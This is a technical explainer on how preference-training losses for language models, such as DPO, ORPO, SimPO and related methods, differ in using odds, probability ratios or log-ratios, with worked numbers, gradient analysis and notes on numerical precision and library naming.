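# Odds, Probability Ratios and Log-Ratios in Preference Losses: How the Choice of Contrast Shapes What a Model Learns

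## How a preference loss compares two responses

A preference loss is an objective for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge preferred one response in each pair. The loss falls as the model's probability of producing the preferred response rises relative to that of the other. Developers usually apply preference losses late in training, when the model can already write and follow instructions, to make it more helpful, more accurate or safer. Every preference loss has to compare two probabilities, and it can use their odds, their ratio or the logarithm of their ratio. All three measures rank the responses in the same order, but they give different sizes for the gap, and this difference grows as the probabilities rise.

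### The probability of a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, three tokens at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 make a response with probability 0.2. The product shrinks quickly as tokens are added, and a hundred tokens at 0.8 each give about two in ten billion. This is why software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, and why some losses replace the product with a per-token average (length normalization).

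Before training on comparisons, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning. They collect good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability p of each one, using −log p as the loss. This teaches the model the right domain and format but shows it no examples of what to avoid. In a small pilot for *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments on dialogue. The probabilities of the rejected responses rose too, and sometimes exceeded those of the preferred ones. The fine-tuning loss rewards the right token at each position but doesn't directly penalize the tokens that made the other response worse.

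A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The model assigns the two responses probabilities p_w and p_l (for "winner" and "loser"). People judged the responses in the early datasets. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of the popular datasets now use a strong model to rate other models' outputs. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took the chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

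### Odds, ratios and their logarithms

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. An odds ratio is one event's odds divided by another's, just as a probability ratio is one event's probability divided by another's. The table applies these definitions to two pairs of probabilities, using natural logarithms.

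| | p_w = 0.2, p_l = 0.1 | p_w = 0.9, p_l = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of probabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Log-ratio | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Odds (chosen, rejected) | 0.25, 0.11 | 9, 0.82 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 11 |
| Log-odds (chosen, rejected) | −1.39, −2.20 | 2.20, −0.20 |
| Difference of log-odds | 0.81 | 2.40 |

In both pairs the chosen response is twice as likely as the rejected one, so the probability ratio and its logarithm stay the same, but the odds ratio rises from 2.25 to 11. Odds are p divided by 1−p, which is close to 1 when p is small but only 0.1 when p is 0.9. Odds are therefore nearly equal to probabilities when p is small and much larger when p is near 1. Epidemiologists have long argued over whether the probability ratio or the odds ratio better describes the effect of a treatment.

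### From a preference to a loss

To turn comparisons into a training signal, most methods borrow a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers the first of two responses is

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

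That difference is the log-odds that a judge *prefers* the first response, whereas the odds in the table are those of the model *writing* a given response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss as a problem of forecasting the judge's preference, and proves that the best possible forecast equals the log-odds of that preference.

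The Bradley–Terry model is also an assumption that real judges can violate. Suppose 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Each score difference is then about 1, so the difference between A and C must be about 2, and the model requires 88% to prefer A to C. If only 75% do, the judges still rank the three responses consistently, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error, because it comes from the form of the model.

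Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the preferences in the data. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is the model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.41 at 0.69, and 0.09 at 2.40. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size σ(−m), which is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/12 at those margins. At a margin of −2.40, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, it is 11/12. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore dominate the update, while pairs with a large positive margin contribute little. Because the slope never reaches zero, training keeps widening a margin long after the model ranks the pair correctly, so the size of the margin matters as well as its sign.

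### DPO and the reference model

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores came from a separate reward model, which developers trained with the loss above. They then trained the language model to earn high reward. A penalty kept it close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the model they had started from. The coefficient β set the strength of the penalty.

In May 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their derivation starts from a known fact: for any reward r, the penalized problem has an exact solution. The ideal model gives each response the probability

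p = q · e^(r/β) / Z,

where q is the response's probability under the reference model and Z is a constant that makes all the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it runs over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(p/q) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. The result is the DPO loss:

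L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log(p_w/q_w) − log(p_l/q_l) ] )

In *Lecture 6*, Lambert implements the DPO loss in four lines of code. This simplicity helped DPO spread, although he says it took the field until autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked. Later models trained with DPO or a variant of it include Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

DPO measures each response's probability relative to the reference model, so it scores how much the probabilities have changed, not how high they are. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4, and training moves these to 0.15 and 0.3. The chosen response's probability has been multiplied by 1.5 and the rejected one's by 0.75, so the expression in square brackets is log 2, a clear improvement as the loss measures it. Yet the model still produces the rejected response twice as often as the chosen one.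 Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.16 would give the same value, even though both responses would have become less likely. Wills and colleagues note both possibilities. The second, in which the chosen response loses probability while the loss improves, is called likelihood displacement.

β decides how large a gap counts as enough. With β = 1, a gain of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of 11 brings the slope factor σ(−m) down to 1/12. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the same reduction takes a factor of 11 to the tenth power, about 26 billion. For whole responses this is less outlandish than it sounds, since a hundred tokens that each gain 27% will get there.

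β affects both how strongly the loss holds the model near the reference and how large each update is, so the textbook rule that a smaller β lets the model move further is only partly right (Kruzhilov, 2026, *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*). The slope of the loss with respect to the bracketed expression has size β·σ(−m), so β multiplies every update. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, the margin m is zero, and the slope is exactly β/2. If β is small enough, training barely starts. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and measured how far it moved from the reference using KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The distance per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while at the smallest settings the model stayed close to where it began.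 Optimizers that adapt their step size partly hide the effect. Because the loss depends only on the product of β and the gap, two runs with different β can show nearly the same loss curve and end at very different distances from the reference.

### ORPO and the odds

Hong and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, proposed ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) in March 2024. They wanted to merge supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, and to do without the reference model. Their loss adds two terms:

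L_ORPO = −log p_w + λ · [ −log σ( log(p_w/(1−p_w)) − log(p_l/(1−p_l)) ) ]

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response. The second has the same sigmoid form as DPO, but its margin is a difference of log-odds. Its weight, λ, was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments. The probabilities are the per-token averages mentioned above. Dropping the reference model halves the number of forward passes (runs of the network over a text) that each training batch needs.

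The original ORPO has no β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) add a β that multiplies the difference of log-odds, so that they can tune ORPO and DPO on the same terms. They also warn that some software calls λ "beta", so a reader of a training configuration should check which of the two it means.

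### What "probability ratio" refers to

Hong and colleagues justify using the odds ratio by comparing it with what they call the "probability ratio", p_w/p_l, which they attribute to DPO and a related method. Their formulas take the logarithm of this ratio and multiply it by β before applying the sigmoid, although the name suggests a loss that uses the ratio itself. The comparison also leaves out DPO's reference model. They are therefore comparing log p_w − log p_l with a difference of log-odds, both of which are on a logarithmic scale.

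Other papers use "probability ratio" differently. Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO avoids the degeneration they saw with a "naive probability ratio objective", meaning a version of their method without the weight σ(−m). The paper that attributes a probability ratio to DPO uses the term in another sense. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses it for p/q, the probability of a single response divided by its probability under the reference model.

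More exact names avoid this confusion. A *log-ratio contrast* is log p_w − log p_l, with or without the reference model's log-ratio subtracted. An *odds contrast* is the log-odds of the chosen response minus the log-odds of the rejected one. A *raw-ratio contrast* uses a ratio of probabilities without taking its logarithm, and neither DPO nor ORPO uses one.

The plain probability ratio measures how much more likely the model is to produce the chosen response than the rejected one. Hong and colleagues use the phrase "how much more likely" to describe the odds ratio, which can be a very different number. In the second column of the table, the odds ratio is 11, but the chosen response is only twice as likely as the rejected one.

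### Same ranking, different training

Without a reference model, the log-ratio and odds contrasts always rank the two responses in a pair the same way. The slope of the log-odds, 1/(p(1−p)), is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, as *ξ-DPO* (2026) notes, so the more likely response also has the higher log-odds. Gaikwad (2025) uses similar reasoning in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* to place ORPO in the same class as SimPO, a loss that uses a length-normalized log-ratio contrast and no reference model. He recommends choosing within a class by convenience and numerical stability.

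The equivalence covers only order. No formula converts one contrast into the other, because the same log-ratio, 0.69, corresponds to a log-odds difference of 0.81 in one column of the table and 2.40 in the other. With β = 1, a log-ratio loss gives both pairs the same value, 0.41, while an odds loss gives the first pair 0.37 and the second 0.09. Gaikwad cautions that losses in the same class can have different gradients and can lead training to different parameters. Anyone choosing between two losses that rank a pair the same way therefore needs to know whether they would teach a model to behave differently.

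## Writing the contrast and choosing the probability it uses

A preference loss has two parts that a developer can choose separately. The contrast turns the probabilities of the two responses into one number, and an outer function turns that number into a loss. DPO and ORPO use the same outer function, −log σ, but different contrasts. Other losses combine DPO's contrast with a different outer function. The developer must also decide whether p is the probability of the whole response or a per-token average. For responses of ordinary length, this choice determines whether odds and probabilities differ noticeably.

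### The main losses side by side

In the table, q is the reference model's probability, logit p is the log-odds log(p/(1−p)), and C is the contrast in the same row. The last column gives the probability each method originally used. The table omits the fine-tuning term that SLiC, CPO, ORPO and ASFT add on the chosen response.

| Loss | Contrast C | Outer function | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(p_w/q_w) − log(p_l/q_l) | −log σ(βC) | whole response |
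| IPO (identity preference optimization) | as in DPO | (C − 1/(2β))² | whole response |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | log p_w − log p_l | max(0, δ − C) | whole response |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | log p_w − log p_l | −log σ(βC) | whole response |
| SimPO | log p_w − log p_l | −log σ(βC − γ) | per-token average |
| ORPO | logit p_w − logit p_l | −log σ(C) | per-token average |
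| ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) | none; scores each response by logit p | −log σ(logit p_w) − log σ(−logit p_l) | per-token average |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | p_w/q_w − p_l/q_l | −log σ(βC) | whole response |
| f-DPO, forward KL | q_l/p_l − q_w/p_w | −log σ(βC) | whole response |
| χPO | DPO's contrast plus the chi-squared one | −log σ(βC), with βC clipped | whole response |
| DDRO (direct density ratio optimization) | none; scores each response by g = (q/p − α)/(1−α) | log(1+g) if chosen, log(1+1/g) if rejected, each passed through log σ | whole response |
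| RDRO (relative density ratio optimization) | none; scores each response by t = log(p/q) | (1+α)·log(1+eᵗ) − t if chosen, (1−α)·log(1+eᵗ) if rejected | whole response |

The outer function determines when a pair has improved enough. With −log σ, the gradient shrinks as the contrast grows but never reaches zero. SLiC's hinge loss is zero once the contrast reaches δ, and the pair then has no further effect on training. PyTorch's documentation accordingly compares DPO to logistic regression and SLiC to a support vector machine, a classifier that ignores correctly classified examples beyond its margin. IPO's loss is lowest when the contrast equals 1/(2β), so training reduces the contrast if it overshoots. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which means the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one should increase by a factor of e⁵, about 148.

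SimPO subtracts a constant γ from the contrast, so a pair needs a larger gap between its chosen and rejected responses to reach the same loss. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) interpret γ as a stand-in for the missing reference model, one that favors every chosen response over its rejected partner by the same factor k. This interpretation fits their tests, in which adding γ to DPO, which already has a reference model, only lowered its scores. But for some datasets, no such reference can exist. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, the reference would have to favor A over C by both k and k².

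### Contrasts that use the ratio itself

The f-DPO losses are derived in the same way as DPO's, but with a different penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the penalty is built from a function f of the ratio p/q, the score is β·f′(p/q), where f′ is the slope of f. The usual KL penalty gives β log(p/q). The chi-squared penalty, f(u) = (u−1)²/2, has slope u − 1, so the difference between the two responses' scores is β(p_w/q_w − p_l/q_l), which uses the ratios without a logarithm.

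χPO uses the chi-squared and KL penalties together, so its score contains both p/q and log(p/q). The logarithm has a technical purpose. Under the chi-squared penalty alone, the best model may give a bad response a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the score then fails for that response. Since log(p/q) runs to minus infinity as p approaches zero, including it rules this out.

These contrasts treat likelihood displacement differently from DPO's. Suppose again that the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4. Training could move these to 0.15 and 0.3, or to 0.08 and 0.16, in which case the chosen response has lost probability. DPO's contrast is 0.69 in both cases. The chi-squared contrast falls from 0.75 in the first case to 0.40 in the second. The forward-KL contrast rises from 0.67 to 1.25.

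The ratio p_l/q_l starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero, so lowering the rejected response's probability adds at most 1 to the chi-squared contrast. The contrast can exceed 1 only if the chosen response has gained probability. In the forward-KL contrast, raising the chosen response's probability adds at most 1, while lowering the rejected response's probability can add any amount.

Raw ratios are hard to train with because they become enormous on whole responses. Modest gains on each token multiply, so p/q can pass a billion within a hundred tokens. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in DDRO, which estimates how much more common a response is among rejected texts than among chosen ones. That ratio has no upper limit and diverges where the two kinds of text barely overlap.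 DDRO's designers saw sudden spikes in the gradient and wrapped each term in log σ to reduce them. With this change, the method loses its main attraction, a proof that the model converges to the annotators' preferences as data accumulates.

RDRO, Takahashi and colleagues' proposed replacement, estimates p/q instead. Its target cannot exceed 1/α, where α is the share of the reference model's responses that annotators would prefer. The loss stops raising the probability of a chosen response when p/q reaches this limit. With α = 0.5, the limit is 2, which a 100-token response reaches when each token's probability rises by only 0.7%. Although RDRO estimates the raw ratio p/q, its formula uses only the logarithm of this ratio, t.

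### What the log-ratio and odds losses assert

With β = 1 and no reference model, the log-ratio loss simplifies to

−log σ(log p_w − log p_l) = −log [ p_w / (p_w + p_l) ].

The fraction is the probability that the model writes the chosen response, given that it writes one of the two. The same steps turn the odds loss into

−log [ p_w(1−p_l) / ( p_w(1−p_l) + p_l(1−p_w) ) ].

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, interpret this expression by treating "this response is valid" as a statement that is true with probability p, independently for each of the two responses. The odds loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the chosen response is valid, given that exactly one of the two is. The table lists the four possible cases, their weights for two pairs of probabilities, and the side for which each loss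 counts them.

| Valid responses | Weight at 0.2 and 0.1 | Weight at 0.9 and 0.45 | Log-ratio loss (CPO) | Odds loss (ORPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.405 | both sides | neither side |
| Chosen only | 0.18 | 0.495 | chosen | chosen |
| Rejected only | 0.08 | 0.045 | rejected | rejected |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.055 | neither side | neither side |

In the last pair, CPO compares totals of 0.9 and 0.45, a ratio of 2. ORPO leaves out the case where both responses are valid, so it compares 0.495 with 0.045, a ratio of 11. When p_w and p_l are small, both responses are almost never valid at once, so the two losses are nearly the same.

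Richardson and colleagues derive these readings mechanically, replacing each p with a statement, 1−p with "not", a product with "and", and a sum with "or". Under this translation, CPO and ORPO share the rule that if the rejected response is valid, the chosen one must be valid too. CPO applies the rule when at least one response is valid (the "one-true" constraint), and ORPO when exactly one is (the "one-hot" constraint). On this reading, ORPO's odds loss suits pairs in which the rejected response is wrong, and fits less well when a judge slightly preferred one of two good summaries.

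The word "valid" applies only loosely, because the logic assumes the two responses are independent, while a model that writes one response cannot also write the other. The values 0.9 and 0.45 add up to 1.35, so they can only be per-token averages, because the probabilities of two different responses to one prompt cannot sum to more than 1.

Richardson and colleagues ran a small case study, but it does not test the difference between the two constraints. They trained Qwen-0.5B on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 preference pairs. They compared CPO with four new losses, each of which assigns the cases in the table differently, and fixed β at 1. A separate reward model scored the answers to held-out prompts. The four losses won between 46.0% and 52.0% of comparisons against CPO, counting ties as wins. Their table of win rates has no row for ORPO.

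Two of the study's new losses count the case where neither response is valid as a success. Training with them drove the probabilities of both responses toward zero, and they had the two lowest win rates. Another new loss beat CPO on 57.9% of prompts from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, but on only 34.7% of questions with false premises. Which cases a loss counts can therefore affect the probabilities a model assigns to responses and the kinds of prompts it handles well, at least in one small model. The win rates come from reward scores, so they do not show how the answers differed.

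### The identity linking ORPO to ASFT

ASFT uses the same log-odds as ORPO but scores each response separately. Its loss simplifies because σ undoes the logit: σ(logit p) = p and σ(−logit p) = 1−p. Without the extra fine-tuning term, the ASFT loss is therefore

A = −log p_w − log(1−p_l).

This is minus the logarithm of p_w(1−p_l), the weight of the single case "chosen only". ORPO divides that weight by the total weight of the two cases in which exactly one response is valid. Taking logarithms gives the identity that Gorbatovski and colleagues prove:

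ORPO's preference term = A + log [ p_w(1−p_l) + p_l(1−p_w) ].

At 0.9 and 0.45, A is 0.70 and the added logarithm is −0.62, and their sum is the odds loss for this pair, 0.09, allowing for rounding. The expression in square brackets never exceeds 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ORPO's term is never larger than A. Gorbatovski and colleagues state this inequality with the condition that p_w and p_l sum to at most 1, but it holds without that condition. This matters because per-token averages can sum to more than 1.

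A low ASFT loss guarantees a low ORPO preference term, but not the reverse, because ORPO's term depends only on the ratio of the two responses' odds, while a low ASFT loss also requires a high p_w. If p_w = 0.01 and p_l = 0.0001, the odds differ by a factor of 101, so ORPO's preference term is only 0.01. The ASFT loss is 4.6 because the chosen response is still unlikely.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a separate fine-tuning term may be redundant in ASFT and ORPO because both losses already contain −log p_w. The argument is sound for ASFT, but in ORPO the added logarithm almost cancels −log p_w when both probabilities are small. Dividing both probabilities by ten would then barely change ORPO's preference term, so that term cannot replace fine-tuning at low likelihoods.

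The identity also assumes β = 1. When β multiplies the log-odds, as in the version Gorbatovski and colleagues test, the identity still holds if σ(β·logit p) replaces p throughout.

### DPO also contains an odds ratio

Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio as an alternative to DPO's ratio of probabilities, but DPO contains an odds ratio of its own. Suppose that a model must write one of the two responses in a pair. Its odds of writing the chosen one are p_w/p_l, and the reference model's odds are q_w/q_l. The logarithm of the ratio between them is

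log(p_w/p_l) − log(q_w/q_l),

which is DPO's contrast with the terms in a different order. If training moves the probabilities from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.15 and 0.3, the odds within the pair rise from 1/4 to 1/2, and the odds ratio is 2. The model's probability of picking the chosen response rises from 1/5 to 1/3, a ratio of only 1.67.

ORPO compares the odds of two responses under one model, where a response's odds are the probability that the model writes it divided by the probability that it doesn't. DPO takes the odds of one response against the other and compares them between two models. DPO is closer to a clinical trial, which compares the same outcome with and without a treatment.

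*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that the DPO margin is positive exactly when the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has risen since the start of training. Every pair therefore starts at a loss of 0.69, whether or not the reference model ranked it correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the model ranks a pair correctly when its loss is at most −log σ(βc), where c = log(q_l/q_w) and q_w and q_l are the reference model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. With β = 1, if the chosen response starts at 0.1 and the rejected one at 0.4, the loss must fall to 0.22. If those probabilities are swapped, any loss up to 1.61 is enough. At a loss of 0.5, the model therefore ranks the first pair incorrectly and the second correctly.

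The same caution applies to accuracy. Wills and colleagues analyze the share of comparisons in which training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with half credit for no change. An untrained copy of the reference model scores 50% on this measure, even if it already ranks most pairs correctly.

### Whole responses and per-token averages

Suppose a chosen and a rejected response each have 100 tokens, with average token log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.7 respectively. A loss can use the probability of the whole response, which is e⁻⁵⁰ for the chosen one. It can instead use the length-normalized likelihood, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is e⁻⁰·⁵ for the chosen one.

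| | Whole response | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, p_w | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.61 |
| Rejected, p_l | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.50 |
| Log-ratio contrast | 20 | 0.20 |
| Odds contrast | 20 | 0.45 |

The odds contrast equals the log-ratio plus log(1−p_l) − log(1−p_w). For whole responses, both of these logarithms are practically zero. Epidemiologists call this the rare-outcome approximation: when p is small, the odds nearly equal the probability. Here, 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² rounds to 1 in standard 64-bit arithmetic, so a program that used whole-response probabilities in ORPO's preference term would get the same result for this pair as with CPO at β = 1.

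With an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a ten-token response already has a probability below 1%. The approximation of odds by probability fails for very short answers, such as a "yes" with probability 0.9 and odds of 9. It also fails for long text that the model predicts with near certainty. A hundred tokens with an average log-probability of −0.001 have a joint probability of 0.90.

With length-normalized likelihoods, the odds contrast in the table is more than twice the log-ratio. Zhao and colleagues show that ORPO's preference term then behaves approximately like a log-ratio loss with β equal to 1/(1−p_l), which varies from pair to pair. The approximation is accurate when the two likelihoods are close. For the pair in the table, it gives a contrast of 0.40 when the actual value is 0.45, but for likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.45, it gives 1.26 when the actual value is 2.40.

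Normalization also changes how large β needs to be. The log-ratio in the table falls from 20 to 0.20, so β must be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. Comparing two losses at the same β is therefore not a fair comparison if only one of them normalizes. In the tuning runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO, 1.0 for SimPO and 0.5 for ORPO.

The choice of probability can even reverse the ranking of a pair. If the rejected response had 40 tokens instead of 100, its total log-probability would be −28, against −50 for the chosen one. The whole-response contrast would be −22, while the normalized log-ratio would stay at +0.20. The log-ratio and odds contrasts are sure to rank a pair the same way only if both use the same kind of p.

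One reason to normalize is to control length. Models trained with DPO can write answers longer than either response in their training pairs. Zhao and colleagues found that adding normalization to DPO shortened the answers at every β they tried. DPO can be normalized without using odds, but ORPO normalizes, uses odds and removes the reference model, so comparing it with ordinary DPO does not isolate the effect of any one change.

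### What "odds" means after normalization

Gorbatovski and colleagues note that a normalized likelihood is not strictly a probability. Suppose a model writes exactly 100 tokens and picks each from two equally likely options. It can write 2¹⁰⁰ different responses, and each has a normalized likelihood of 0.5. These values sum to 2⁹⁹, whereas the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1. So if p is the normalized likelihood of a response, 1−p is not the probability that the model writes something else.

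Hong and colleagues nevertheless explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not. The chosen response in the table has normalized odds of 1.54. By their explanation, the model would write this exact text 61% of the time, but the actual probability is about 2 in 10²².

ORPO's "odds" are better read as the odds of a single token. If every token had the same probability, the normalized likelihood would be the chance of producing the next token correctly, given the text so far, and the odds would compare that token with all alternatives. Real token probabilities vary, so this reading is only approximate. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.37 have a geometric mean of 0.61, which gives odds of 1.5, but the geometric mean of their separate odds is 7.6. ORPO's "odds" are best understood as a function of the average log-probability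 that grows steeply as the normalized likelihood approaches 1, so results about the odds of real events do not automatically apply to them.

### When p approaches 1

Computing log-odds requires log(1−p), which goes to minus infinity as p approaches 1. Computers can round p to 1 before it gets there, because the numbers they can store have gaps between them. Just below 1, the gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.004 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. In bfloat16, a likelihood above about 0.998 rounds to 1, which makes log(1−p) minus infinity. If this happens only to the chosen response, the preference term is zero, but the gradient calculation can multiply zero by infinity and return an undefined value. If it happens to both responses, the term itself is undefined. The log-ratio contrast avoids this problem because it doesn't use 1−p.

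The ORPO trainer that Hugging Face added to its TRL library in 2024 computed log(1 − p) as log1p(−exp(x)), where x is log p and log1p(z) is an accurate routine for log(1 + z). This preserves precision when p is tiny but not when p is near 1, because exp(x) can round to 1 before log1p is applied. A safer formula near 1 is log(−expm1(x)), where expm1 computes eˣ − 1 directly. For x = −10⁻⁹ in 32-bit arithmetic, the first formula gives minus infinity and the second gives the correct value, −20.7. Keeping the log-probabilities in 32-bit from the start also makes the failure much rarer.

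The names of metrics logged during training can be misleading. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines "log_odds_chosen" as the average odds contrast, so an infinite or undefined value there points to this failure. It defines "log_odds_ratio" as the average of log σ applied to the contrast, so this metric is never positive, even when the model strongly favors the chosen responses.

The meaning of "beta" also differs between libraries. In TRL's ORPO trainer, beta is λ, the weight of the preference term relative to the fine-tuning loss. EasyDeL, another training library, documents an ORPO loss in which beta multiplies the log-odds difference inside the sigmoid, with 0.2 as an example value. A developer who copied a beta of 0.2 from TRL to EasyDeL to set the preference term's weight would instead change how large a log-odds gap counts as enough.

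## Computing what each contrast pushes at high and low likelihoods

A gradient step on a preference loss raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The push on a response is the weight the step gives to that change. The log-ratio contrast gives both responses the same push. The odds contrast gives the likelier response a larger push, which can be very large for a rejected response whose likelihood is close to one. When both likelihoods are small, the two contrasts give similar pushes.

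### From contrast to push

Any loss of the form −log σ(βC) has a slope of size β·σ(−βC) with respect to the contrast. Multiplying this slope by the rate at which C changes with a response's log-likelihood gives the push on that response. For log p_w − log p_l the rates are +1 and −1, so the two pushes have the same size. With β = 1 and no reference model, each is

σ(log p_l − log p_w) = p_l / (p_w + p_l).

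A reference model changes the size of the pushes but keeps them equal. As the derivation in *P²-DPO* (2026) shows, the reference probabilities don't depend on the parameters being trained, so they drop out of the derivative. A DPO step therefore moves the parameters along

β·σ(−βC) · (∇log p_w − ∇log p_l),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to all the parameters. Every pair starts with a push of β/2, however likely or unlikely its responses are.

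The odds contrast needs one more step. If log p rises by a small amount ε, then p rises by pε and log(1−p) falls by pε/(1−p). The log-odds, log p − log(1−p), rise by the sum of the two changes, which is ε/(1−p). With β = 1 the pushes are therefore

chosen: δ/(1−p_w), rejected: δ/(1−p_l), where δ = 1/(1 + odds ratio).

Because δ contains a factor 1−p_w, the push on the chosen response simplifies to p_l / (p_w + p_l − 2p_w p_l). This is the log-ratio push with 2p_w p_l subtracted from the denominator, a term that is negligible at low likelihoods.

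| p_w, p_l | Log-ratio, each response | δ | Odds, chosen | Odds, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.45, 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.67 | 9.17 |
| 0.01, 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The row with 0.6 and 0.5 is typical of the length-normalized likelihoods that ORPO uses. In that row, the odds contrast pushes about twice as hard as the log-ratio, and similarly hard on both responses. The pushes become lopsided when one likelihood is near 1. When the chosen response is at 0.9 and the rejected one at 0.45, the model already ranks the pair correctly, and the odds contrast mostly raises the chosen response. With the likelihoods swapped, it mostly lowers the rejected one.

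These pushes come from the preference term alone. ORPO multiplies them by λ and adds a push of 1 on the chosen response from its fine-tuning term. With λ = 0.1, the pushes for the last lopsided pair are 1.17 on the chosen response and 0.92 on the rejected one, which are much closer together than 1.67 and 9.17.

### The limits near certainty

If p_w approaches 1 while p_l stays fixed, the push on the chosen response approaches p_l/(1−p_l), the odds of the rejected response, and the push on the rejected response goes to zero. If p_l approaches 1 while p_w stays fixed, the push on the rejected response grows like 1/(1−p_l). At p_w = 0.45, it is 99 when p_l is 0.99 and 999 when p_l is 0.999. The push on the chosen response diverges only if both likelihoods approach 1 together, which can happen when they are length-normalized. The true probabilities of two different responses sum to at most 1,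 so with them the push on the chosen response never exceeds 1.21.

All of this assumes β = 1. The β that Gorbatovski and colleagues add leaves the factors 1/(1−p) unchanged but replaces δ with 1/(1 + odds ratio^β). If β is below 1, δ no longer shrinks fast enough to cancel 1/(1−p_w), and the push on the chosen response diverges too. With likelihoods of 0.99 for the chosen response and 0.45 for the rejected one, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises that push from 0.82 to 4.2. In their mathematics runs on two Qwen 2.5 models, the best β for ORPO was 0.001 and 0.005. At these values δ is close to 1/2 for almost any pair, so the push on the chosen response is roughly β/(2(1−p_w)) and, unlike in the original ORPO, can keep growing as p_w approaches 1.

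### ORPO's own account of its gradient

Hong and colleagues derive the same factors and use them to justify the odds ratio. They say that 1−P in the denominator "amplifies the gradients" when the likelihood P is low. But in their formula, the factor 1/(1−P) increases with P, from 1.01 at a likelihood of 0.01 to 10 at 0.9. In their next sentence, they say that adaptation to the chosen responses accelerates "as the likelihood increases", which agrees with the formula and contradicts their previous claim. The revised version of March 2024 still contains both sentences.

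The derivation also has sign errors. The printed gradient of the loss lacks its leading minus sign, so gradient descent using that formula would lower the likelihood of the chosen response. In the appendix, one line drops the minus sign from the derivative of log(1−P), but the following lines treat it as present. Neither error affects trained models, because software differentiates the loss itself.

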